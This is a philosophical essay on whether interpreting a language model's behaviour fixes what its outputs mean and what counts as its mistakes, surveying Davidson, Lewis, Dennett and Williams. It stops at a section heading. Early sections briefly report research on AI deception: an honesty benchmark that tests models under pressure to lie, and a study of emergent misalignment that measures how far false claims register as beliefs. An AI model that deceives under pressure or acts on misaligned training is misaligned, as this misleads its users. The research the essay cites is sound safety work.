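# Whether a language model's content and standards are fixed by interpreting its behaviour

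## What is being asked about a language model's content and standards

Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the view that a system has a belief, a desire or a meaning just when the best interpretation of it assigns one. The best interpretation is the one that best meets the theory's own criteria, such as making the system come out rational. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed the view mainly with people in mind. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have given it a new application because they produce fluent and mostly sensible text by means quite unlike those of a human brain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) applied the view to them in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. On their account, a system can count as having beliefs and intentions because of patterns in its overall behaviour, even if it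 is not conscious and no particular part of it corresponds to any one belief.

Beliefs and sentences can also be wrong, so a further question is where a model's standards come from. A standard is whatever determines whether an output or a state is correct or mistaken. Perhaps the interpretation that settles what a model's words mean also settles what counts as a mistake for it, or perhaps something else has to set the standard.

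An example illustrates both questions. Suppose that thousands of people ask an assistant for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" almost every time, but once it answers "Sydney". The "Sydney" answer might express a false belief, or it might be a slip by an assistant that believes the capital is Canberra. It might be a pretence, if the conversation prompted the assistant to play an ignorant character. Or it might be only a string of letters that a human reader takes for an answer.

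Each description leads to different predictions. An assistant with the false belief should also send a tourist to Sydney to see the national parliament, whereas one that made a slip should give the right answer when asked again. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, uses this kind of difference. It treats a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if the model is under no pressure to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. It then compares that answer with the model's output under pressure. Answering "Sydney" only under pressure is a failure of honesty, while answering it consistently without pressure is a failure of accuracy.

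*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses pretence using two players, Callum and Roberta, who act out the parts of Cadenza and a queen. An observer could credit both the players and their characters with minds, making four in all. Crediting only the players with minds predicts the game equally well, provided that they want to keep the pretence going. It predicts better when the game breaks down, as when Roberta does something grossly out of character and Callum stops to object. By the same reasoning, a model's answer "Sydney" is pretence if a standing belief that the answer is Canberra, plus a readiness to play along, best predicts what the model does once the user drops the game.

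Such tests are hard to run on a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context can change what a model believes, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An experimenter who sets up a new situation to find out what the assistant believes about Canberra may have changed that belief or prompted the assistant to play a role.

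Some also defend the description "nothing of the kind". *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that LLMs lack the communicative intentions that meaning requires, though it grants that their outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues the opposite. It traces the usual view that meaning requires intentions to the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1957 explained meaning through a speaker's intention to influence the minds of an audience.

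Real outputs are harder to interpret than the invented one. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reproduces a very small model's answer, which correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital but then describes it as the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with more than three million people. Canberra is inland and has a fraction of that population. One could read the passage as a string of false claims about Canberra, or as a muddle of several cities under one name. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a transcript in which another small model, working out where the Sydney Opera House is, writes "Then there's Sydney, which is the capital". Sydney is the capital of New South Wales but not of Australia, so a reader has to decide what the sentence means before judging whether it is true.

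### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes in a context, which is the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives out a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the steps between the input tokens and the output probabilities. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The network then computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's final list. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same across conversations. The activations are the temporary numbers the network computes for the current context.

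At this point the model has not yet answered. A sampling procedure picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Suppose that the probability of "Canberra" is 0.998 and that of "Sydney" 0.001, and that the procedure draws tokens at exactly these rates. In ten thousand fresh conversations with the same wording, about ten answers will begin with "Sydney". Until the draw, those ten runs have the same weights and activations as all the others. When a person makes a slip of the tongue, something in the speaker went differently from usual, but here the only difference can be a random number drawn outside the network. The runs diverge only after the draw, because "Sydney" is now in the context and affects whether the text that follows supports or retracts that answer.

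The figure of 0.001 is the probability of a token, not the model's degree of belief that Sydney is the capital, since the same claim can be worded in many ways. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no workable way to get from the probability of tokens to confidence in what sentences state.

Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next token in a vast body of text. Post-training then adapts the network to conversation, using example dialogues and human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The two stages reward different outputs. If a quiz-show contestant who knows no geography is asked for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" may be the better prediction of the next word in the transcript, but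 it is a bad answer for an assistant to give a student. Inferring from pretraining that a model does nothing except predict tokens is a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference overlooks post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

### Content and the theories of what fixes it

The content of a sentence or state is what it is about and represents as being so, which allows it to be true or false. A propositional attitude is a state with this kind of content, such as the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia or the wish that it were not. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, while a judgement someone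 is making right now is occurrent. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. More generally, a disposition is what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not they ever arise, so an assistant's dispositions include the answers it would give to questions that nobody will ask it.

Metasemantics is the study of what makes words and states have the content they have. Chalmers illustrates it with the plus sign. It is a semantic fact that "+" means addition, and a metasemantic explanation of that fact might be the way a community uses the sign. Interpretationism is one metasemantic theory, and its main rivals start from particular states inside a system.

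According to causal and informational theories, a state's content depends on what normally causes it or what it carries information about. An activation pattern would be about Canberra because it reliably correlates with Canberra through the text people have written about the city. According to teleosemantic theories, content depends on what evolution or training selected a state to do, so the pattern would be about Canberra if training preserved it because it helped the model get facts about Canberra right. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to views that make reference depend on fine-tuning with human feedback, since two identical networks could then refer to different things merely because of their histories, and engineers copy networks all the time. According to inferential-role theories, content depends on the connections among states or expressions, such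 as the inference from "Canberra is the capital" to "the national parliament sits in Canberra".

Interpretationists begin with the whole pattern of behaviour and assign contents to make sense of it. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains a related idea from the philosopher David Lewis by comparing contents to the numbers we use for temperature. We use numbers to keep track of how hot things are because relations among the numbers mirror relations among the temperatures, though a warm room does not itself represent the number 25. Similarly, on Lewis's picture, contents are labels we use to keep track of the causal roles of someone's beliefs and desires.

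### Three separate claims

The idea that interpretation settles what a language model means can cover three claims, and someone can accept any one without the others.

Claim A is that the best interpretation of a model's behaviour fixes its content. If this is right, the "Sydney" answer is about the capital of Australia because that is what it is about under the assignment of beliefs and meanings that makes the best sense of the assistant.

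Claim B is that the best interpretation also fixes standards. A false answer is not always a mistake. If the assistant is writing lines for a character who failed geography, "Sydney" is false but is the right word to give the character. The answer is a mistake only if the assistant was stating facts, or should have been. A defender of claim B would derive this from the interpretation itself, on which the assistant aims to answer truthfully. A critic can agree about the content of the answer but base the standard on something else, such as what post-training rewarded or what users may fairly expect. One can also hold claim B without claim A. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, hold that a model's words may refer through causal chains that run back through the training text to people and places. Someone who accepts this could hold that the chains determine what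 "Sydney" names, but that interpretation determines whether the model is asserting, joking or playing a part.

Claim C limits the material for an interpretation to the model's actual and possible outputs and its user population, meaning the people who ask it questions, rely on its answers and correct them. This excludes the weights. Claim A does not require this limit, and some accounts of interpretation do not impose it. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who must work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from the facts about him as a physical system. Those facts cover all of his material parts and his physical history, so the interpreter may look inside his head. Chalmers contrasts this with Davidson's version, in which the interpreter has only behaviour, and adds a computational version for AI systems, in which the interpreter's data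 include the network's weights, activations and history.

Claim C also adds the user population. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had put his problem in an "unduly individualistic way", since others of Karl's kind matter as well as Karl. It is fairly clear who those others are for a person, but for a language model they might be copies of the same network, other models, or the people who talk to it. Under claim C, they are the people who talk to it. Someone who ties meaning to a community's use of words, without ranking interpretations, could accept claim C and not need claim A.

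### Whether behaviour makes content or only shows it

On the constitutive reading of interpretationism, to have a belief is to behave, or be ready to behave, in suitable ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) ascribes this reading to Davidson and Dennett, on whose view having beliefs and desires consists in one's behaviour being suitably interpretable as rational in the light of them. On the evidential reading, behaviour is a sign of belief, as fever is a sign of infection, and the belief itself is something further. Lewis set aside the question of how an investigator could find out what Karl believes and asked instead "how do the facts determine these facts?" A supporter of any rival theory can accept the evidential reading and use every behavioural test that an interpretationist uses.

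Research on language models often moves between the two readings. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say that a model "believes" a fact, in their sense, if it behaves as if it does. Later they warn that behavioural evaluations cannot show whether a model believes a fact or has merely learned to follow what is in the prompt. Their definition fits the constitutive reading, while their warning makes sense if belief is something beyond behaviour, or if the evaluations sampled too little of the relevant behaviour.

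The readings have different consequences when two models behave alike but differ internally. Suppose two assistants give the same answers in every possible context, and both insist that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In one, training has erased whatever the network carried about Canberra being the capital. In the other, that information is intact and the network still uses it, but an added mechanism changes the output to "Sydney" whenever the capital comes up. On the evidential reading, the first assistant may believe that Sydney is the capital while the second does not, in which case the second one's behaviour misleads us. If the constitutive reading and claim C are both true, the assistants do not differ in what they believe, provided that they also have the same users. If the constitutive reading is true and claim C is false, they may or may not differ, because an interpreter with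 Lewis's data must also take their internal workings into account.

One experiment comes close to this case. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared ways of making a model assert falsehoods. One was character training, which gives the model a historical figure's outlook, and another was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across many subjects. On the larger model tested, the character-trained versions stood by their false claims in about 62 percent of challenges and the misaligned version in 56 percent. The study also used a probe, a classifier that reads a network's activations, to measure how far the false statements had moved towards the region of true ones, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The shift was 0.12 after character training and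 0.28 in the misaligned model.

Someone who takes the evidential reading will see similar behaviour with different depths of belief behind it. But the false claims concerned different subjects, and the misaligned model reasoned onward from its claims more often, in 82 percent of tests against 70 percent. A defender of the constitutive reading can therefore trace any difference in belief to a difference in dispositions. The paper also acknowledges that the probe may track something close to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

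## How an interpretation is supposed to fix belief, desire and meaning

If having a belief consists in being interpretable in a suitable way, something has to settle which interpretation is the right one. Interpretationists describe a procedure for this. It starts from data about a subject, stated without mentioning what the subject believes, wants or means. The candidates are all the ways of assigning beliefs, desires and meanings to that subject, including absurd ones. A scoring rule ranks the candidates by how rational they make the subject, given the data, and the candidate with the highest score is correct. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, gives a version of the rule that one can write as a formula:

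J* = the J in S for which R(J, E, D) is greatest

Here J* is the correct assignment, S is the set of candidate assignments, E is the subject's evidence, D is its dispositions to act, and R measures how rational the subject would be if J were true of it. R stands in for a theory of rationality, and nobody knows how to compute it. Nobody has to carry out the search, since Lewis introduced his all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the problem.

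### Four versions of the procedure

Davidson's version dates from 1973 and grew out of W. V. Quine's work on translation. According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, Quine asked how someone could match the sentences of an unknown language with those of a known one, whereas Davidson asked what an interpreter could know that would be enough to understand a speaker whose language and attitudes were unknown at the start. Suppose that a speaker accepts the sentence "Zuli" whenever it is raining and rejects it whenever it is dry. She may mean that it is raining and be right every time, or mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. An interpreter cannot tell what she means without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what she means. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter must work out both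 together.

Davidson broke the deadlock with charity, the rule that an interpreter should make the subject largely rational and, on some versions, largely right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides his principle into coherence, which requires the speaker's beliefs to fit together logically, and correspondence, which requires her beliefs about her surroundings to mostly match what the interpreter takes to be there. Correspondence rules out a speaker who is always wrong about rain. The interpreter then looks for a finite set of rules from which the truth conditions of every sentence in the language can be derived.

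Davidson's data are the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which she holds them true. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so he later tried to derive it from her choices. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* describes how this would work. The interpreter offers the speaker pairs of sentences and observes which sentence in each pair she would rather have true. The pattern of her choices shows which of her words means "not both", and the interpreter can use that word to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter then uses decision theory, the mathematical theory of how choices depend on beliefs and desires, to estimate how strongly she believes each sentence.

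Lewis treated Davidson's problem as part of a larger one, in which nothing about Karl's mind is given, not even which sentences he holds true. He proposed six principles for choosing among interpretations, one of which was his own version of charity. Rationalization requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for the movements of his body. Ideally, each thing he does should have the highest expected utility of his options, which is the value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by how likely he thinks they are. Truthfulness connects his words to a convention of speaking truly that he shares with the people he usually talks to. Generativity requires the rules of meaning to be finite and preferably simple. Under the manifestation principle, the sentences Karl is disposed to utter should normally express his beliefs, unless he has a reason to deceive. The triangle principle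 requires his beliefs to be the same whether we report them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just more behaviour, and then to assign meanings to his words. He thought Davidson's method put too much weight on language and too little on what people do without speaking. An assistant that only writes text provides hardly any non-verbal behaviour, though one that runs programs or books flights provides more.

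Lewis's version of charity also uses information that an observer of behaviour would not have. Lewis asked what we would have believed with Karl's evidence and training, so an interpreter should ascribe to Karl the errors that his life would have led us to make, rather than our own beliefs, as a crude charity would. Suppose that two assistants with the same dispositions both answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. One learned from texts that wrongly named Sydney, and the other learned from accurate texts. The first assistant's training makes the belief reasonable, which counts in favour of ascribing it. Lewis's interpreter has more reason to suspect that the second is joking or playing a part. Claim C limits the interpreter to outputs and users, so it leaves no basis for treating the two assistants differently.

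According to Kathrin Glüer's reading, reported in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, Davidson used narrower data because he held that speakers communicate what they mean, so the evidence for it must be available to an ordinary listener. A supporter of claim C could say the same about a chatbot, since its users understand it without seeing its weights. But this argument depends on Davidson's view of communication, so a general commitment to interpretationism is not enough to support it.

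In his postscripts, Lewis relied even less on the individual's behaviour. He imagined a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state amounts to storing a particular number in register 17. In one defective calculator, that state lacks its usual effects. Lewis thought that we should still credit this calculator with storing the number, because the best scheme for interpreting calculators of that model does so. Similarly, Karl believes that he is a fool if he is in the state that amounts to that belief in most members of his kind, even if he does not act as if he believes it. By this reasoning, a damaged copy of an assistant could answer "Sydney" while believing that Australia's capital is Canberra.

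Dennett called his version the intentional stance. One can predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, from the design of its program, or by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move. The third method is the intentional stance, which predicts what a system will do by working out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, a system has those beliefs and desires if the strategy works reliably. A good interpretation predicts a great deal of the system's behaviour from very little. The interpreter assumes that the system is rational in order to make predictions, more than looking for the interpretation that makes it as rational as possible.

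In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its physical parts, but knowing where it is helps to predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett noted that some critics rejected the comparison because they thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions, and others because they thought them obviously real. He thought beliefs were real patterns in behaviour. He also thought that if two interpretations predicted the behaviour equally well but differed in the beliefs they attributed, no deeper fact would make one of them correct.

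Williams (2021) builds his version in three layers in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, which summarises his 2020 book of the same name. The bottom layer is perception and the immediate control of movement, which he explains by function. For example, a given bend of the metal strip in a thermostat represents a given temperature because the strip's function is to bend that way at that temperature. Perceptions get their content in roughly the same way, but beliefs do not, because a belief can be false while everything in the believer works as it should. Someone may believe on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, even if it then falls.

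Williams uses interpretation to fix the second layer, belief and desire. The correct interpretation of the states between perception and action is the one that makes the agent most rational. This requires facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action, and Williams treats these as further facts that physics does not supply. Public language is the third layer, and its sentences get their content from the thoughts that speakers conventionally use them to express. A language model is hard to fit into this order because its input is text, which on Williams's account gets its meaning last, and it is not obvious what in the network would play the role of perception in the first layer.

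### Why coherence does not choose between interpretations

A simple case shows why interpretationists need more than behaviour and coherence. Suppose that a woman carries an umbrella just when

chance of rain × loss from getting wet > cost of carrying the umbrella

where the chance is how likely she thinks rain is, and the loss and the cost measure how much she minds each thing. An observer offers her heavier and lighter umbrellas one morning and finds that she is indifferent when the cost is 1. The product on the left must therefore also be 1. Perhaps she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 and puts the loss at 2. Perhaps she thinks the chance is only 0.1 but hates getting wet, with a loss of 10. Both interpretations make her consistent, and on both she does exactly what someone with those beliefs and desires should do.

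Observing her for longer does not automatically settle the matter. Suppose that the observer offers her a ticket that pays a prize only if it rains, and that she would give up to 0.5 for it. She may think the chance of rain is 0.5 and value the prize at 1. Or she may think the chance is 0.1 and value the prize at 5 on a rainy day, when she would be glad of some consolation. The trick works generally. Replace her chance of rain p with some other chance q, neither of them 0 or 1, and multiply the value of everything that could happen to her in the rain by p/q. For any such outcome,

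q × (p/q × value) = p × value

so the outcome contributes as much to her decision as before. A similar adjustment takes care of dry weather. An observer can block the trick by assuming that a prize is worth the same to her wet or dry, but that is an assumption about her desires, and her desires are what the observer set out to discover.

Language models raise the same problem. An assistant that declines to answer a medical question may be treating its answer as doubtful, or as probably right but extremely harmful if wrong. A record of which questions it declines is not enough to tell which.

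Lewis and Davidson both hoped that decision theory would do better. They relied on Ethan Bolker's theorem about Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory. The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some degrees of belief and desire fit them. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* objects that many different sets of degrees fit, unless there is no limit to how good or bad the agent takes things to be, because preferences determine only the products of probability and value. In its example, a woman called Karla considers two possibilities. She has a successful career in both, but in one it snows in London in December and in the other it snows in Copenhagen. She may well think snow is likelier in Copenhagen, but all her preferences together do not determine which possibility she believes more strongly.

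Stronger theories remove the indeterminacy by assuming more about the agent. Leonard Savage's theory delivers a single set of probabilities, but it requires the agent to have preferences about impossible acts. Even a weakened version requires an act that has the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. James Joyce's theory adds facts about which propositions the agent believes more strongly, but these are among the facts the interpreter was supposed to work out. Richard Bradley's theory adds preferences between conditional statements. Someone might rather learn that if there is chicken, white wine will be served with it, than that if there is beef, beer will be served with it. No choice we could offer her would reveal that preference. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* concludes that no existing decision theory lets an interpreter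 derive an ordinary person's beliefs from physical facts alone.

Interpretationists disagree about what follows when two interpretations tie. Davidson compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade, which record the same temperatures. The comparison does not fit the umbrella case, where the woman thinks rain is as likely as not on one interpretation and unlikely on the other. Lewis accepted indeterminacy where no interpretation satisfies every principle and several compromises are equally good, as perhaps with a compulsive thief's confused desires. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. He wrote that a proof that they could would show only "that we have not yet found all the constraints".

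Evidence also constrains interpretation. Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which is consistency among one's beliefs and between one's actions and goals, from substantive rationality, which is responsiveness to reasons, such as believing what one's evidence supports. If the woman has just read a forecast that gives an even chance of rain, the interpretation on which she gives rain a chance of 0.5 makes her more substantively rational than the one on which she gives it 0.1, so it scores higher.

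Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, a review of Williams's book, gives a more extreme case. An enemy throws a rock at Sally, an early human with no language, and she jumps out of the way. On the natural interpretation, she believes the rock is coming towards her and wants it to miss. On a perverse one, she believes the rock is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks jumping aside will magically make it turn round. Both interpretations make sense of her jump, but the perverse one gives her beliefs that conflict with what she sees and a desire for pain that she has no reason to have.

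*Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that, to apply charity, an interpreter must already know what Karla's evidence is and how strongly she took it to support various conclusions before she acquired it. Williams's bottom layer supplies the first, because function fixes what Sally perceives before anyone asks what she believes. For the second, he relies on facts about what evidence justifies. But if rational people can read the same forecast and reach different estimates of the chance of rain, several interpretations of the woman with the umbrella will still be equally good.

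### Exchanging what the words refer to

Another problem of choice arises inside sentences. Let f be a rule that pairs Canberra with Sydney, Sydney with Canberra, and everything else with itself. Now interpret an assistant's words in a twisted way. Each name refers to whatever f pairs with its usual referent, so "Canberra" refers to Sydney. Each predicate applies to whatever f pairs with the things it usually applies to. "Is the capital of Australia" usually applies to Canberra, so on the twisted interpretation it applies to Sydney. Writing F for the usual meaning of a predicate and F* for the twisted one,

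f(a) is F* exactly when a is F

The two changes therefore cancel out. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true on the usual interpretation because Canberra is the capital, and true on the twisted one because "Canberra" refers to Sydney and Sydney has the property of being paired by f with the capital. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false on both. Relations such as "is north of" can be reinterpreted in the same way, and f could rearrange everything in the universe instead of two cities.

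Since F* means being paired with something that is F, the sentences have the same truth value in all possible circumstances, and every valid inference remains valid. This permutation argument shows that if charity requires only that whole sentences be true, it gives no reason to prefer the usual interpretation to the twisted one. Lewis conceded a related point in 1974, that without some further principle, the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what their parts mean.

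Lewis later proposed such a principle, as *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* describes. Some properties are more natural than others in that they mark real similarities among things, and these are better candidates for what a word means. Being a capital is not a very natural property, but it is more natural than being paired by f with a capital. But Lewis took the perfectly natural properties to be those that physics discovers, and people rarely talk about these. In Noam Chomsky's example, the sea contains far more besides H2O than a cup of tea does, yet we call the sea "water" and not the tea. The distinction seems to depend on human interests, so physical naturalness would not help an interpreter much in drawing it.

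Williams derives a preference for natural properties from rationality. People use general concepts to explain what they observe, and bizarre properties are unfit for real explanations. If an interpreter takes Sally to mean a bizarre property by "red", then on that interpretation she explains her observations with hopeless hypotheses. The usual interpretation makes her more responsive to reasons, so it does better under the existing scoring rule.

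Imogen Dickie challenges this idea with an example. Sally sees red balls turn upwards in mid-flight and concludes that redness makes them do so, but in fact a demon hits them with a tennis racquet whenever it likes. Redness explains nothing here, so it seems no better than a twisted property, yet Sally can plainly think about the ball in front of her. Williams replies that Sally reasons well from misleading data. Her hypothesis is false, but it explains what she has seen well, and a hypothesis about twisted redness would not explain it well.

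The answer is plausible for concepts that people use in explanations, but Pautz points out that "plus" and "game" are not obviously concepts of this kind. It is unclear how Williams's derivation would show that "plus" stands for addition rather than a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to compute. This is a version of Saul Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus".

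### Objections from Pautz and Chalmers

Pautz (2021) accepts much of Williams's approach but rejects three parts of it, including its account of perception. Pautz argues that when Sally sees a tomato, the way it looks to her is enough to give her a reason to believe that something round is there, and that how things look depends only on her internal state. Williams holds that the content of her perception depends on a function, and that functions depend on history. He therefore accepts that if an exact duplicate of Sally came together by chance in a world with no other living things, the duplicate's experience would represent nothing and give it no reason to believe that anything round was there. He admits that it takes him effort to resist the opposite thought.

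Pautz's second objection is that Williams makes belief depend on hidden facts about how the brain is organised. In his 2020 book, Williams required each of a subject's core beliefs to correspond to a distinct inner state. Pautz imagines a twin of an early human with the same experiences and dispositions, whose behaviour comes from a neural network that does not divide into such states. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there. Pautz adds that if a person's brain switched between the two designs every hour, the person would notice nothing, and it is hard to accept that all his beliefs would come and go.

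Pautz also imagines that the inner symbols for "red" and "green" are swapped throughout someone's brain for ten seconds, with no effect on experience or behaviour. If content attaches to inner symbols, the person has wildly false beliefs about colours during that time, without any sign of it. He finds it clear that the beliefs stay the same and only the symbols that carry them change.

Williams's revised theory no longer requires a thinker to have separate inner states. Instead, the set of candidates S depends on the kind of thinker. If a thinker has sentence-like inner states, an interpretation assigns contents to their word-like parts. If it thinks with something more like maps, the interpretation assigns contents in a way that suits maps. Other thinkers may need contents assigned to whole states or to the whole subject at a time. Williams says he never meant to assume that octopuses, aliens,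 group agents and future general AI all have a language-like structure inside. But he still holds that hidden facts about a thinker's inner workings matter, because a creature could match Sally's experiences and actions by using an enormous table of stored responses, and he thinks it would not share her beliefs.

The revision strengthens the case for beliefs in neural networks, since it no longer requires one identifiable state per belief. But it does not support claim C, because an interpreter must know how a language model's network is organised inside to know which set of candidates suits the model, and the model's outputs and users may not show this. Pautz's own theory supports claim C no better. He wants beliefs to depend on surface facts, but he counts conscious experience among these and holds that understanding requires it.

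Pautz's third objection is about language. Williams derives the content of sentences from the content of thoughts, so on his account it should be possible in principle to have any thought without a language. Pautz thinks that nothing an early human without language did could give her the belief that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. He suggests that simple beliefs come from interpretation of the usual kind, while a person can have sophisticated beliefs by accepting already meaningful sentences of a public language.

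Williams replies with the example of a shepherd who has no words for numbers. The shepherd watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and closes the gate after the eleventh because he wants exactly eleven inside. With a vastly better memory, he could do the same for millions. Williams thinks language matters because it extends memory and lets people reason together, not because it gives thoughts their content.

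If Pautz is right, an assistant could perhaps acquire beliefs about distant cities by accepting English sentences about them, and this would suit a system trained on text. But it would first have to understand and accept the sentences as well as produce them, which on his view requires consciousness.

Chalmers argues in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that Williams uses more than he needs when he starts with perceptions whose content is already fixed and then adds substantive rationality. Williams adds it because of what he calls the bubble puzzle. Perception and action concern only a limited region around a person, so an interpreter could reassign the contents of all her thoughts about the world beyond that region without affecting how she copes within it. Chalmers answers that spatial concepts can keep their content when she applies them beyond the region. Someone who perceives that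 two things are a metre apart can form a thought about a distance of a metre, and by combining such distances she can think about objects 200 metres away, even if she sees only 100 metres.

Williams doubts that perception gives such a clear starting point, based on the permutation argument. Suppose a word-like part of a perceptual state has the function of responding to things a metre apart. Given any rearrangement that maps each object to a counterpart, we can define a twisted relation that holds between two counterparts exactly when the original objects are a metre apart. An event that involves two things a metre apart then also involves the twisted relation between their counterparts, so a function specified only by the event does not select one relation over the other. Chalmers would need a more discriminating notion of cause or function to select the right relation, while Williams prefers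 to select it by appealing to rationality.

Chalmers also questions whether substantive rationality belongs in the scoring rule. He says we can easily imagine agents with no morals and, with a little more effort, agents who never learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine an agent who accepts "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" but rejects "the match is off", or one who never acts to achieve its goals. He infers that deduction and the pursuit of goals help to fix content, and that morality and inductive reasoning probably do not.

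If Chalmers is right, a language model that draws poor conclusions from evidence could still have definite beliefs, provided that its inferences and choices are coherent. But the fact that we can easily imagine the amoral agent is weak evidence for his view, since we may be taking the contents of its thoughts for granted when we imagine it. His restriction also removes the most direct reason for preferring one interpretation of the woman with the umbrella, although he could answer that her belief about rain gets its content from how she came to hold it.

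Chalmers favours inferentialism, an inferential-role theory on which certain key inferences fix what a word means. "And" means what it does because people infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infer each of those from "it is cold and wet". Chalmers notes that Williams's explanations of logical and moral words already look like this, and he asks what interpretation adds. Williams answers that an inferentialist must identify the key inferences for every concept that any thinker could have. He has no method for doing this for "cat" or "carburettor", let alone for the concepts of octopuses, and he doubts that human thought is tidy enough for there to be one. An interpretationist can appeal to the whole pattern of someone's thinking instead, but this leaves Williams with little specific to say about what makes "cat" mean cat.

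### Whose interpretation counts

Rationality is a matter of judgement, which raises the question of whose judgement the scoring rule uses. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* observes that three charitable people with different beliefs and desires would interpret Karla in three different ways. Lewis's principle of charity attributes to Karl the beliefs we think he ought to have. To the objection that this is only our opinion, Lewis replied by asking whether we should instead use an opinion we do not hold.

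If actual interpreters determine content, then content is relative to them. A cautious user might take an assistant's "Canberra" as a report of what it believes, while a playful user takes it as a line in a quiz. The assistant would then have a belief relative to the first user but not the second. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports that Williams also finds this idea circular, because the users' own interests and beliefs would depend on how others interpret them, and so on without end. He therefore prefers to read Dennett, who stressed how useful it is to ascribe beliefs, as describing our practice of interpreting one another rather than explaining what beliefs are.

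Tadeusz Zawidzki, a defender of Dennett whom the same paper discusses, thinks the circle is harmless because it involves only behaviour and dispositions at every stage. People and some other animals have evolved to detect a certain kind of pattern in behaviour, and detecting it is also behaviour with that kind of pattern, which others can detect. This answers the worry about the circle, but it doesn't resolve disagreements caused by interpreters wanting different things.

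*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* gives interests a smaller part. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we could not understand it, perhaps because lions care about such different things. If so, the right interpretation of a lion should follow the lion's interests, not ours. The paper uses John Hawthorne's idea that any agent interested in whether something is so is thereby interested in whether it is true. All interpreters therefore have a reason to use the notion of truth, whatever else they care about, and the content they should assign does not vary with their personal concerns. This answers the charge of relativism in general terms, but does not show that an interest in truth settles the water and tea cases.

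An ideal interpreter avoids these problems, and Lewis and Williams both have one in mind. The paper argues that there is no principled limit on what this interpreter may know. Bees see ultraviolet colours that we cannot, and it would be absurd to deny this because we can't check it with our own eyes. We should use optics to interpret the bee. But if the interpreter may use theoretical knowledge of this kind, there is no obvious reason to exclude knowledge of brains.

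The same reasoning applies to a network's weights. They are harder for people to understand than its answers, but that is no reason to withhold them from the interpreter, because the theory allows the interpreter to know everything relevant. A defender of claim C has to argue that the weights are irrelevant to content, and so needs a reason like Davidson's, that the people a speaker talks to must be able to work out whatever the speaker means.

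## Whether the thing interpreted is a network, a character or a conversation

An interpreter has to know whose behaviour to interpret. With Karl this is easy, because one body does everything he does. With a language model it is less clear. If a user tells the network that it is a doctor, it asks about symptoms. If another user tells it that it is a villain, it sends travellers to the wrong city. If a third tells it to act as a Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code, and gives it a line that prints "Sydney", it replies "Sydney", and nobody would take this as a claim about capitals.

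Someone who attributed all these replies to a single believer would find that it contradicts itself constantly, while someone who interpreted each conversation separately would find several fairly coherent subjects. So whether a model has any definite beliefs can depend on which subject is chosen.

### Chalmers's four candidates

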